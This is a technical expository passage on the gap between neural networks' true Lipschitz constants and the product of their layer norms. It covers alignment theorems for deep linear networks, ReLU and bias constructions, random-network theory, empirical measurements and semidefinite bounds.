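Small steps can also limit the Lipschitz constant, because weights that stop moving cannot become large. *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (Sung, Kratsios and Forman, 2025) proves a bound on the Lipschitz constant that holds with high probability for two-layer networks whose step size eventually decays fast enough. In the paper's toy experiments, networks trained with a constant step size were about as smooth as those trained with a decaying one, which the theorem does not explain.

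## Products of layer norms in deep linear networks

A deep linear network has no activations, so it computes a linear function, f(x) = Wₖ⋯W₂W₁x, whose Lipschitz constant is ‖Wₖ⋯W₁‖₂. One can compute this constant directly by multiplying the matrices and finding the largest singular value, without using the product of layer norms as a bound. These networks are still useful for studying how loose that bound is, because without ReLUs the only possible source of slack is misalignment between layers, and there are theorems about how training changes this misalignment.

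Without ReLUs, the product of layer norms is exact exactly when each layer maps a direction it amplifies most to one that the next layer amplifies most, in an unbroken chain from input to output. The other singular directions can be arranged in any way.

### The alignment theorem

Ji and Telgarsky study gradient flow on a deep linear network with a single output, trained on two linearly separable classes. They assume that the loss decreases strictly to zero as the score for the correct class grows, as the logistic loss does, that the initial weights are not a critical point, and that the initial loss is no greater than that of the zero function. Training can fail without the last condition. For example, suppose the network computes (w₂·w₁)x and is trained on the single input x = 1 with the exponential loss. If it starts with w₁ = −w₂, the two vectors stay opposite, so the score −‖w₁‖² is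 never positive and the loss never falls below 1.

Under these assumptions the loss goes to zero and the Frobenius norm of every layer grows without limit. Write uᵢ and vᵢ for the output and input directions that layer i amplifies most. Then

‖Wᵢ/‖Wᵢ‖_F − uᵢvᵢᵀ‖_F → 0 and |vᵢ₊₁·uᵢ| → 1,

so each normalized layer approaches a rank-one matrix and adjacent layers align. For the logistic and exponential losses, the end-to-end vector w = (Wₖ⋯W₁)ᵀ also satisfies

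w / (‖Wₖ‖_F⋯‖W₁‖_F) → ū,

where ū is the unit vector whose decision boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training point. This part holds for almost all datasets in which the training points nearest to that boundary span the input space.

The proof starts from the fact that gradient flow keeps Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁ − WᵢWᵢᵀ constant. If the constant is zero, the two matrices are equal. The eigenvectors of Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁ are the input directions of layer i + 1, those of WᵢWᵢᵀ are the output directions of layer i, and the eigenvalues are the squared singular values. Adjacent layers therefore have the same nonzero singular values and matching directions. The network has one output, so its last layer is a single row and has rank one. Every earlier layer must then have rank one too.

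With any other initialization the difference is not zero, but it stays the same size while the weights grow. The quantity ‖Wᵢ‖_F² − ‖Wᵢ‖₂² is zero for a rank-one matrix. It is zero in the last layer, and going back one layer can raise it only by an amount that the initial weights determine. It therefore stays below a constant D in every layer throughout training. A similar calculation bounds the alignment error, the squared sine of the angle between uᵢ and vᵢ₊₁:

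1 − (vᵢ₊₁·uᵢ)² ≤ (D + ‖Wᵢ₊₁(0)‖₂² + ‖Wᵢ(0)‖₂²) / ‖Wᵢ₊₁‖₂².

It remains to show that the norms grow and the loss vanishes. Large layers can have a small product if they are badly aligned, and the gradient of the first layer could then become small while the loss is still high. The bound on the alignment error rules this out, because it forces large layers to be nearly aligned, which makes their product large. Ji and Telgarsky therefore prove alignment and the convergence of the loss together.

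The consequence for the certificate follows in one line, since no spectral norm exceeds the Frobenius norm:

1 ≤ ‖Wₖ‖₂⋯‖W₁‖₂ / ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Wₖ‖_F⋯‖W₁‖_F / ‖w‖ → 1.

The slack factor of the layer-norm product tends to 1, and so does that of the product of Frobenius norms, which is normally a much looser bound. The smallest certified radius over the training set tends to the largest margin that any linear classifier without a bias can achieve on those data, where the margin is the smallest distance from a training point to the decision boundary. This margin is still very small if the two classes nearly touch.

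The theorem also holds for gradient descent with smooth losses and suitably shrinking steps. Finite steps disturb the balance between layers, but for the logistic loss the squared lengths of all steps sum to at most 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, so the imbalance becomes negligible as the weights grow. However, the formula in the proof requires very small steps, about 0.000000025 for four layers with norms of up to 9. Ji and Telgarsky leave constant step sizes as an open problem.

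### Several outputs and higher rank

With several outputs the last layer can have any rank, so the argument for rank-one layers no longer works. The layer-norm product can still be exact. For two exactly balanced layers,

(W₂W₁)(W₂W₁)ᵀ = W₂(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₂ᵀ = W₂(W₂ᵀW₂)W₂ᵀ = (W₂W₂ᵀ)²,

and repeating the substitution for k layers gives (WₖWₖᵀ)ᵏ. The singular values of the whole network are therefore the k-th powers of those of its last layer. As Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, note, all balanced layers share the same nonzero singular values. So the norm of the product is ‖Wₖ‖₂ᵏ, which is also the product of the norms, and the slack factor is exactly 1 at any rank.

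Here are three ways to write the matrix diag(4, 1), with spectral norm 4, as a product W₂W₁:

| W₁ | W₂ | Layer-norm product | Slack factor | Total squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 1) | diag(2, 1) | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| diag(1, 1) | diag(4, 1) | 4 | 1 | 19 |
| diag(1, 4) | diag(4, ¼) | 16 | 4 | 33.06 |

Only the factorization into diag(2, 1) and diag(2, 1) is balanced. The factorization with the identity is unbalanced but still exact, so balance is sufficient but not necessary for exactness. In the factorization with slack 4, W₁ amplifies the second coordinate most, and W₂ then shrinks it by a factor of 4.

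This last pair of factors counts as aligned under the definition for several outputs in *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues, 2020), which requires only that the singular vectors of adjacent layers match, in any order. That is too weak to make a certificate tight, because the singular vectors for the layers' largest singular values must also match each other. Balance guarantees this because it matches the singular values of adjacent layers along with their singular vectors.

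Radhakrishnan and colleagues also prove that, among all pairs of layers with a given product, aligned and balanced ones have the smallest total squared weight. A preference for small norms therefore favours an exact certificate here, unlike in the |x| network. But gradient flow doesn't always reach the smallest weights. Suppose training with a squared loss starts at the factors diag(1, 4) and diag(4, ¼), and the target is diag(4, 1). The loss is already zero, so the weights don't change and the slack factor remains 4. Weight decay would gradually remove the imbalance.

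They count alignment as preserved only if the singular vectors of the inner layers also stay fixed. Under this definition, they prove that for three or more square layers and the squared loss, training preserves alignment only for special data, as in matrix factorization or in autoencoding, where the network learns to reproduce its input. In their experiments with 256 images of handwritten digits, training did not preserve an aligned initialization under either the squared or the cross-entropy loss. These results are consistent with the exactness of balanced networks, because under gradient flow the singular vectors of a balanced network can turn as long as adjacent layers turn together, and the slack factor then stays at 1.

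Convolutional layers are harder to analyze, even without activations. Their weights repeat across the image, and gradient flow preserves only the difference between the total squared weights of adjacent layers, not the whole matrix WᵢWᵢᵀ − Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that, given enough generic data, a linear network with layers restricted in this way cannot both fit the data exactly and be fully aligned, except in trivial cases. The slack might still be small, since an exact certificate needs only one aligned chain of directions, but this no longer follows from balance.

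### Nearly balanced layers

Random initialization never gives exact balance. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018) points out that the condition holds approximately when the initial weights are close to zero. For two layers it is easy to work out how much slack a small imbalance can cause. Let δ be the spectral norm of W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, and let σ be the spectral norm of W₂. The substitution used above now leaves an error term, which lowers the squared norm of the product by at most δσ². The squared norm of W₁ is at most σ² + δ. Together these give

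slack factor ≤ √((σ² + δ)/(σ² − δ)) whenever δ < σ².

With δ = 0.1 and σ² = 2, the slack factor is at most 1.05. The bound does not involve the rank or the number of outputs.

This small slack can remain with a squared loss, but with the cross-entropy loss, the weights grow large relative to the imbalance once gradient flow has made the training loss low enough, and the slack factor tends to 1. The same holds at any depth, because the imbalance vanishes when all layers are divided by their growing common scale. The layer-norm product therefore also becomes exact in the limit for deep linear classifiers with many classes, and the argument does not rely on low rank.

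Gradient descent changes δ a little at each step. For the squared loss on whitened inputs (transformed so that their second-moment matrix is the identity), Arora and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, approximately balanced layers remain so throughout training. The initial network must be closer to the target matrix than any rank-deficient matrix is. For a two-layer network that is closer by 0.5 and a target of Frobenius norm 1, the initial imbalance must be at most about 0.00012 and the step size at most about 0.0000025.

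### How long alignment takes

Ji and Telgarsky prove that alignment happens in the limit but don't give a rate. One can estimate a rate by combining their bound on the alignment error with a theorem from *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. In a homogeneous network with k layers, the norm of the weights grows in proportion to (log T)^(1/k), where T is the training time for gradient flow and the sum of all step sizes for gradient descent. The alignment error is then at most a constant times (log T)^(−2/k).

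For four layers and T = 1,000,000, this factor is 13.8^(−1/2) ≈ 0.27. A million steps of size 0.01 give T = 10,000 and a factor of 0.33. Reducing the factor to 0.1 would require T ≈ 10⁴³. With two layers, the factor is 0.07 at T = 1,000,000, so the slow decrease is mainly due to depth.

Neither paper gives this estimate, and the growth theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it is worth checking in a case that one can solve. Take four exactly balanced rank-one layers, all aligned with a single training point of length 1, and the exponential loss. The spectral norm σ of each layer then obeys

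dσ/dt = σ³e^(−σ⁴).

At time 1,000,000, σ² is about 4.4, so 1/σ² is about 0.23, which roughly matches the estimate of 0.27. At time 10¹², σ² is still only 5.9.

The constant in front matters more than this factor, and it depends on the scale of the initial weights. Consider a four-layer network with 100 inputs, 100 neurons in each hidden layer, one output, and random initial weights of variance 1/100. The numerator in the bound on the alignment error is then more than 100, mostly because each square layer starts with a squared Frobenius norm of about 100, while the output row starts with about 1. The bound gives no information until σ² exceeds 100, which in the solvable case would correspond to a loss of e^(−10,000).

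If the initial weights are a hundred times smaller, the numerator falls by a factor of 10,000, to about 0.012, and the alignment error is below 0.3% by the time σ² reaches 4.4. So the theorem can give a useful bound for a training run of ordinary length if the network starts from small weights, but with a standard initialization it guarantees nothing over any realistic run. The layers may align sooner than the bound guarantees. For example, if the initial weights are exactly balanced, the layers are aligned from the start, even though the numerator is positive.

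Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, found the same dependence on scale in diagonal linear networks, a simpler model in which each neuron connects to only one neuron in the next layer. They analysed networks of depth D trained with the exponential loss from initial weights of size α. For large α, such a network behaves like its linearization until the training loss falls to about exp(−c·α^D), for some constant c. With D = 4, α = 4 and c = 1, that loss is about 10⁻¹¹¹.

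The alignment bound has a threshold of the same form. The bound's numerator is proportional to α², and σᵏ is roughly log(1/loss), so the bound becomes small only when log(1/loss) is well above αᵏ. Moroshko and colleagues conclude that some of the limits in the theory appear only at losses well below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In their simulations, networks with moderate initial weights and realistic losses matched neither the linearized behaviour nor the limit.

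Larger steps can speed this up. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, raising the step size as the loss fell brought the training loss of a convolutional network on handwritten digits below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ within 9,000 epochs, far too small for standard floating-point arithmetic. In the solvable four-layer case, such a loss would correspond to σ² ≈ 43.

Imperfect alignment does not necessarily make the certificate bad. If the layers have rank one, the slack factor is the product of 1/|vᵢ₊₁·uᵢ| over adjacent layers. An alignment error of 0.27 at each of the three junctions in a four-layer network gives a slack factor of 1.6. This is well above the limit of 1 but much smaller than the factor of about 40 that Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated for a convolutional classifier.

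### Layers that multiply to the identity

Kuang and colleagues consider the opposite extreme from rank one, where the layers are square and Wₖ⋯W₁ = I, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. They prove that the product of the layer norms is also 1 if and only if every layer has condition number 1, meaning that all its singular values are equal.

The proof is short. Since the layers multiply to the identity, the inverse of any layer Wᵢ is the product of all the others in cyclic order. Its norm is therefore at most the product of the other layers' norms, which gives

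‖Wₖ‖₂⋯‖W₁‖₂ ≥ ‖Wᵢ‖₂‖Wᵢ⁻¹‖₂ = condition number of Wᵢ.

The slack factor is thus at least the largest condition number of any layer. For the pair diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2), the slack factor and both condition numbers are 4. A matrix with condition number 1 is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix and stretches every vector equally. If all layers are of this kind, the product of the layer norms is exact.

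The certificate is exact for rank-one layers in one theorem and for layers with the highest possible stable rank in the other. Both results follow from balance, which makes each layer's singular values the k-th roots of the whole network's singular values. If the network computes the identity, these roots all equal 1, so every layer is orthogonal. A network that computes a single score has only one nonzero root, so every layer has rank one.

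For the identity, exactness also implies balance, up to a scale factor for each layer. The identity stretches all directions equally, so if one layer amplifies some direction more than the others, other layers have to undo it, and the product of layer norms includes the amplification but not the correction. Exactness does not imply balance for a target such as diag(4, 1), where the unbalanced factors diag(1, 1) and diag(4, 1) are also exact.

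Low rank doesn't make the product of layer norms tight unless the layers are also aligned. Two rank-one layers whose directions meet at 60° have a slack factor of 2, and at 90° the network outputs zero and the slack factor is infinite. For random directions in 100 dimensions, the cosine is typically around 0.1, which gives a factor of about 10 for every pair of adjacent layers. Low rank isn't necessary either, since layers with orthogonal weight matrices have full rank and no slack, although interval bounds can still be loose for them. In the theorem of Ji and Telgarsky, low rank accompanies an exact layer-norm product only because a single output and growing, nearly balanced layers produce both.

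This also limits what their AlexNet experiment can show. They plot the ratio ‖Wᵢ‖₂/‖Wᵢ‖_F for the last three layers during training and find values much larger than the minimum for matrices of those shapes, which is 1/64 for the 4096-by-4096 layer. This ratio is one over the square root of the stable rank, so the experiment shows that the layers have low effective rank. It does not measure the angles between the leading directions of adjacent layers, and the slack factor depends on those angles.

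## Lipschitz bounds once ReLU activations and biases are added

Adjacent layers of a deep linear network align because gradient flow preserves the balance between their whole weight matrices. With ReLUs between the layers, gradient flow preserves only the balance between each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The leading directions of balanced ReLU layers can therefore be at any angle, and in the |x| network they are perpendicular. Even where the directions match, the ReLUs may switch off neurons that carry the signal.

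### Neurons that are never on together

The spectral norm bound has no slack for a single square layer followed by ReLUs. Kuang and colleagues show that for almost every square weight matrix, some input activates all the neurons at once, and near that input the layer can stretch a small change by its full spectral norm. With square matrices, slack first appears when another linear layer follows the ReLUs.

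For a network f with one hidden layer and one output, the ReLUs can at most halve the Lipschitz constant. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) proves that L(f) ≥ ½L(f̃), where f̃ is f without its ReLUs. To see why, let v be the direction in which f̃ rises fastest. Far out along v, the neurons whose incoming weights point towards v are on and those whose weights point away are off. Far out in the opposite direction, the two groups swap. The slopes of f along v in these two regions add up to the slope of f̃ along v, which is L(f̃), so at least one of them is at least ½L(f̃).

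So if training aligned the two layers perfectly, meaning that ‖W₂W₁‖₂ = ‖W₂‖₂‖W₁‖₂, the slack factor of the ReLU network would be at most 2. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) reaches this limit because it computes x, which has slope 1, and the product of its layers' spectral norms is 2.

With two hidden layers there is no such limit. The function ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)) has one neuron per layer, so its layers can't be misaligned, yet it is zero everywhere. ReLUs can also make a network much steeper than its linear version, as in the |x| network.

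The slack in the layer-norm product multiplies with depth. A chain of m copies of the |x| network still computes |x|, because taking the absolute value again changes nothing, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Each copy contributes two matrices of spectral norm √2, so the layer-norm product is 2ᵐ, which is 1,024 for ten copies. Merging the last matrix of one copy with the first matrix of the next leaves the product unchanged, because the merged matrix has spectral norm 2. All the matrices have rank one, and scaling the merged layers to equal norm balances every neuron without changing the product.

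Training towards a large parameter margin would not produce this network. In every copy after the first, one of the two neurons computes ReLU(−|x|), which is always zero. At a KKT point of the margin problem, a neuron that is off at every training point has zero weights. Removing these neurons reduces the product of the layer norms to 2, the same as for a single copy.

But subtracting ½ after the first copy, ¼ after the second, and so on brings the exponential factor back. Every neuron is then active for some input between −1 and 1. After ten copies, the network computes a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces with slopes 1 and −1, so its Lipschitz constant is still 1, while its layer-norm product is still 1,024.

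### Dead neurons, biases and rescaled neurons

Kuang and colleagues attribute the looseness of the layer-norm product to dead neurons, biases and ill-conditioned weight matrices, and give a construction for each.

A dead neuron outputs zero on every training example. If it computes ReLU(1000h), where h is negative for every training example, the product of layer norms includes a slope of 1,000 that has no effect on the training data. This slope is not necessarily slack, because other inputs may turn the neuron on, and then the true Lipschitz constant includes it too. However, ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every input, so the whole product is slack.

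A dead neuron's weights get zero gradient from the loss, so training on the loss alone doesn't change them. With the logistic loss, the other weights keep growing, so the dead neuron's weights slowly become negligible by comparison. With a squared loss, the dead neuron's weights can stay at their initial size permanently. Weight decay shrinks them, but slowly at common settings.

The construction for biases uses one input and n hidden neurons:

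f(x) = Σᵢ (−1)ⁱ ReLU(x + i), for i = 1, …, n.

As x rises from −n, the neurons turn on one at a time. Their outgoing weights alternate in sign, so the slope alternates between 0 and a value of magnitude 1, and the Lipschitz constant is 1. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √n, so the product of their norms is n. With 100 neurons, the slack factor is 100.

A second network has the same weights, but its biases are 1 for the odd-numbered neurons and −1 for the even-numbered ones. All the neurons with negative outgoing weights turn on first, so the slope reaches −50 before the others cancel it. Its slack factor is 2. A valid bound that ignores the biases must be at least 50 for both networks, so it is at least 50 times too large for the first. Kuang and colleagues conclude that any such bound can be too large by a factor on the order of the width, per layer.

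A key step in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) is that a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant is at least that of the same network with all biases set to zero, because biases become negligible far from the origin. The layer-norm product is the same for both networks, so removing the biases never tightens the certificate, and for given weights the slack is largest when the biases are zero. In the example with 100 neurons, setting the biases to zero makes the alternating terms cancel completely, so the slack factor is infinite.

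The third construction rescales single neurons. Rescaling one neuron of the |x| network by a factor of 1000 raises the product of the layer norms from 2 to about 1000.

Balance rules out rescaling because it fixes how each neuron divides its total strength between incoming and outgoing weights, but it still allows the other two constructions. In the dead pair, the inner neuron has weights of 1000 and −1000, and the outer neuron can also have an outgoing weight of 1000. In the bias construction, all incoming and outgoing weights have size 1. Gradient flow also counts the biases as incoming weights, but spacing them 0.001 apart instead of 1 keeps the neurons almost balanced and leaves the slopes unchanged.

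A preference for small norms doesn't remove the slack that comes from biases either. In a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, neuron k changes the slope of f by |aₖwₖ| at the point where it switches. Let V be the sum of the sizes of all slope changes along the line. Then V ≤ Σₖ|aₖwₖ| ≤ ‖a‖‖w‖, so whichever weights compute f,

slack factor ≥ V / L(f).

For |x| this gives 2, and for the network with 100 staggered neurons it gives 100.

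Some training sets force this ratio to be large. Suppose eleven training points lie at 0, 1, …, 10, their classes alternate, and the network must give each a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct class. The average slope between neighbouring points then has magnitude at least 2 and changes sign at each of the nine inner points, so V is at least 9 · 4 = 36. If biases don't count towards the norm, every network with the smallest total squared weight has V = 36, a layer-norm product of 36 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, which gives a slack factor of 18.

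### How rank enters

In a balanced two-layer network with a single output, small total squared weight means a small value of

R = Σₖ|aₖ|‖wₖ‖ = ‖a‖₂‖W‖_F.

The layer-norm product is ‖a‖₂‖W‖₂. The ratio of the two is ‖W‖_F/‖W‖₂, which is the square root of the stable rank of W. Therefore

layer-norm product = R / √(stable rank of W).

For fixed R, a lower stable rank makes the certificate larger. With R = 100, the layer-norm product is 10 for a stable rank of 100, 20 for a stable rank of 25 and 100 for a stable rank of 1. A lower stable rank concentrates the same total squared weight in fewer directions, and the spectral norm measures the largest of them.

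Whether the slack also increases depends on the true Lipschitz constant. Here are three networks with 100 hidden neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights all have size 1, so that R = 100 for each:

| Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Stable rank | Layer-norm product | Lipschitz constant | Slack factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All perpendicular | Any signs | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All equal | All positive | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
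| All equal, staggered biases | Alternating signs | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

When the weights are rank one, the certificate can therefore have no slack or a slack factor of 100. The certificate for the network with perpendicular weights is exact and ten times smaller than for the other two networks.

High rank can in fact guarantee a tight bound. Suppose the incoming weight vectors of a two-layer network are linearly independent, which requires at least as many inputs as hidden neurons. Then some input turns on all neurons together, whatever the biases. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least ‖W₂W₁‖₂, which is at least ‖W₂‖₂ times the smallest singular value of W₁. This gives

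slack factor ≤ σ_max(W₁) / σ_min(W₁).

Kuang and colleagues prove the same inequality for square W₁ with the absolute value as the activation. The bound is exact if all singular values are equal, but if they range from 1 down to 0.01, the inequality guarantees only that the bound is within a factor of 100. A preference for low effective rank makes the singular values less equal, which weakens this guarantee.

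Low rank also restricts which neurons can be on together. In a rank-one layer, the pre-activations move along a single line as the input varies, and each neuron switches at most once on that line. Such a layer with n neurons can therefore reach at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ on/off patterns, or 11 of 1,024 for ten neurons. Having fewer patterns makes it less likely that one connects the leading directions of two layers well.

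The slack factor can depend heavily on which activation patterns are available. Suppose two adjacent layers have rank one. Let u be the output direction of the first and v the input direction of the second, both random unit vectors in a high dimension. If every pattern were available, the best one would keep exactly the neurons with uⱼvⱼ > 0. Their products sum to about 1/π, so the slack factor would be about 3.1. Without biases, however, the first layer has only two patterns apart from zero input. Either the neurons with positive uⱼ are active, or those with negative uⱼ are. With 100 neurons, the sum over either group usually has absolute value below 0.1, so the slack factor is usually above 10.

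### Networks with random weights

Theory for random networks describes the slack before training. The network has d inputs, one output and h hidden layers of n neurons each. Its weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1 in the last layer and 2/n in all others, so each hidden layer preserves the squared length of its input on average.

Geuchen and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of a random network with one hidden layer is of order √d with high probability, at any width and for any distribution of the biases. The layer-norm product, however, grows with width. When n is much larger than d, the first matrix has spectral norm close to √2 and the output row has length close to √n, so the product is about √(2n). The slack factor is therefore of order √(n/d), which is 10 for 100 inputs and 10,000 neurons.

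Depth has a stronger effect. Dirksen and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of a wide random network with h hidden layers and no biases is of order √(d·ln(eh)), where e is Euler's number. Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by only 1.8, but the nine added square layers multiply the layer-norm product by about 2√2 ≈ 2.83 each, or about 11,600 in total. The slack factor therefore increases roughly 6,400-fold, up to constants that the theorem leaves unspecified.

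The theorem requires a width of at least order d·h⁶·ln(eh). For ten layers, that is millions of times the input dimension, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to networks that people use. With random biases from a fixed, symmetric distribution with light tails and a bounded density, the proved upper bound is of order √d·(√h + √(ln n)). This bound still grows far more slowly with depth than a product that nearly triples with each layer.

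Training therefore starts with a large slack factor in deep networks, and implicit regularization would have to remove it.

### Measurements on trained networks

*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) uses the product of the layer norms as the upper bound and the largest slope at any training example as the lower bound. For a network with several outputs, the slope is the spectral norm of its matrix of derivatives. The true Lipschitz constant lies between the two bounds, so the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is at least as large as the slack factor. This ratio overstates the slack if the network is steepest away from the training data.

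With two-dimensional inputs, one can search the whole input space for the largest slope. Khromov and Singh trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on 45 points from three overlapping classes until it classified all of them correctly. The largest slope was 136 at the training points and 144 at a million points across a square around the data. The layer-norm product was 389, which gives a slack factor of about 2.7. Their fully connected networks have no biases, so the slope is constant along every ray from the origin, and the square represents the whole plane because it contains the origin. A square twice as wide gave the same largest slope.

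They also tracked the bounds during training on MNIST1D, a small dataset of 40-number signals derived from handwritten digits. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. The difference between them grew a lot, but the ratio of the upper bound to the lower rose by only about 5%. With 65,536 hidden neurons, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound only 10-fold, so the ratio fell to a quarter of its initial value. This agrees with the theory for random networks, in which a wider network starts with a higher ratio, leaving more room for it to fall.

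The ratio doesn't fall steadily, though. After epoch 2,500, the narrower network's upper bound grew like the 0.59th power of training time and its lower bound like the 0.46th power. This increased the ratio by a factor of about 1.6 over the remaining 80,000 epochs, so it must have fallen earlier. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the powers were 0.22 and 0.29, so the ratio kept falling slowly. Unlike deep linear classifiers, these networks show no sign of a common tendency towards a slack factor of 1.

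Depth had less effect on the ratio of the upper to the lower Lipschitz bound after training than before it. Khromov and Singh fitted power laws in depth to both bounds for networks of width 64 with up to five hidden layers. At initialization, the upper bound grew as depth^0.3 and the lower bound fell as depth^−2.5, so their ratio grew as depth^2.8. After training, the ratio still grew, but as depth^1.3. Training thus seems to remove some of the slack that depth creates.

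For ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on the ImageNet dataset, the upper bound was already about 10²⁷ at initialization, and after training it exceeded the lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude. Spread evenly over 50 layers, the initial bound is a factor of about 3.5 per layer, close to the 2.83 for random square layers, and the gap after training is a factor of about 6.3 per layer. The fitted growth rates imply that the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound increased about 16-fold over the last 30 of the 90 epochs. This training run used momentum and weight decay, so ordinary weight decay didn't keep the bound tight.

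Part of this gap comes from the upper bound's worst-case rules for ResNet50's skip connections and batch normalization, rather than from misaligned weight matrices. For a skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, the bound adds 1 to the block's Lipschitz constant. For batch normalization, which rescales each feature separately, the bound uses the largest scale.

The lower bound might also be far below the global Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh computed it on 200,000 training images, and a check on the smaller ResNet18 suggests that using the full training set would raise it by only about 10%. Blending pairs of the 1,000 images where the network was steepest shifted the distribution of slopes by less than a factor of 2. For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, moving the training images adversarially changed the estimate by at most 6%. But all these inputs lie near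 real images, and ResNet50, which has 150,528 input dimensions, could be much steeper elsewhere. The 40 orders of magnitude are therefore an upper limit on the slack. This makes little difference for certifying a decision on a real image, because the upper bound is so large that it gives a useless radius even if it is exact.

Standard attention layers in vision transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs, so there is no product of per-layer norms to compute. Khromov and Singh report only lower bounds for these networks.

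Their results also include evidence that training can keep the true sensitivity small. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the largest slope at a training image first rose with width and then fell:

| Width | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope | 148 | 634 | 756 | 172 | 124 | 106 |

The peak lies close to the width at which the network has as many parameters as there are training examples, which here is between 11 and 12. Wider networks can fit the data in many ways, and gradient descent finds smoother fits even without a penalty for steepness. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, the upper bound also peaked and then fell. For fully connected networks on MNIST1D, however, the upper bound began to rise again at the largest widths, so a smoother network doesn't necessarily have a smaller certificate.

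Kuang and colleagues measured smaller ratios on smaller networks, which they trained without a penalty as a baseline for penalized training. These networks used pairs of cosines and sines, or versions of the absolute value, as activations instead of ReLUs. For the lower bound, they started from training examples and searched for the pair of inputs with the largest change in output per unit of distance between them. The middle column gives the norm they used to measure changes.

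| Dataset and activation | Norm | Upper bound | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, cosine and sine | ℓ2 | 179 | 106 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, cosine and sine | ℓ2 | 187 | 59 | 3.2 |
| MNIST, absolute value | ℓ1 | 1,405 | 21.5 | 65 |
| MNIST, absolute value | ℓ∞ | 20,649 | 248 | 83 |

The network for Iris, a dataset with four measurements per flower, had one hidden layer of width 4. The network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, had two hidden layers of width 128. The choice of norm matters much more here than the step from one hidden layer to two. The induced ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms of a matrix add up absolute entries along its columns or rows, so they don't reflect cancellation between positive and negative weights.

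Adding a penalty on the squared Frobenius norms, as weight decay does, lowered the upper bound for the MNIST network with cosines and sines from 187 to 36, and the lower bound from 59 to 18. The ratio of upper to lower bound fell from 3.2 to 2.0. Smaller weights thus came with a smaller true Lipschitz constant and a somewhat tighter upper bound, but the upper bound could still be up to twice the true constant.

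The same network without any penalty shows that slack in the Lipschitz bound was only part of the problem. Attacks of Euclidean length ½ raised its test error from 1.7% to 13%, yet the certificate could not guarantee the correct class for any test image at that radius. An exact Lipschitz constant would have enlarged each certified radius by a factor of at most 3.2. Because the certificate had already failed for every image at a radius of ⅛, the enlarged radii would all have been below 0.4. Even the exact global constant was therefore too large, compared with the score gaps, to certify any image at radius ½.

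### What semidefinite and local bounds recover

Better upper bounds can recover some of the lost tightness without changing the network. LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) uses the fact that a ReLU has slope between 0 and 1, so when its pre-activation changes, its output changes in the same direction and by no more than the same amount.

The |x| network shows how this helps. Let the input change by Δ, and let p and q be the resulting changes in ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The slope limits imply p(Δ − p) ≥ 0 and q(−Δ − q) ≥ 0. Multiplying out confirms the identity

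Δ² − (p + q)² = (Δ − p + q)² + 2p(Δ − p) + 2q(−Δ − q).

Every term on the right is at least zero, so the output change p + q is never larger in size than Δ. This proves a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is exact. Applying the identity to each copy in the stack of ten gives a bound of 1 for the whole stack, while the product of the layers' norms gives 1,024.

LipSDP searches for such proofs automatically. It assigns a nonnegative multiplier to each neuron's inequality (both multipliers are 2 here) and looks for the smallest bound that can be proved from the weighted inequalities. This is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. Solving it takes polynomial time, but large networks require a lot of computation.

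LipSDP's inequalities contain no biases, so it can't remove slack that depends on them. For the network with 100 staggered neurons, its bound is at least 50, although the true constant is 1. For ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)), the bound is at least a million, because a large enough bias would turn the outer neuron on. Rescaling causes no slack if every neuron has its own multiplier, since the multiplier can compensate for the change of scale. Kuang and colleagues point out that rescaling does cause slack in LipSDP-Layer, a faster variant.

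The tightness of LipSDP on ordinarily trained networks is harder to determine. Kuang and colleagues cite upper bounds between 50 and 500 from the LipSDP paper for MNIST networks about as accurate as theirs. They object that much of the literature judges such bounds by their improvement over the layer-norm product, without comparing them with a lower bound on the true constant. For a deep network, a bound could be a thousand times smaller than that product and still be far larger than the true constant.

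A local Lipschitz bound holds only in a region around one input. Unlike LipSDP, it uses bounds on each neuron's pre-activation over that region, so it needs a worst-case assumption only for neurons whose pre-activation could be either positive or negative there.

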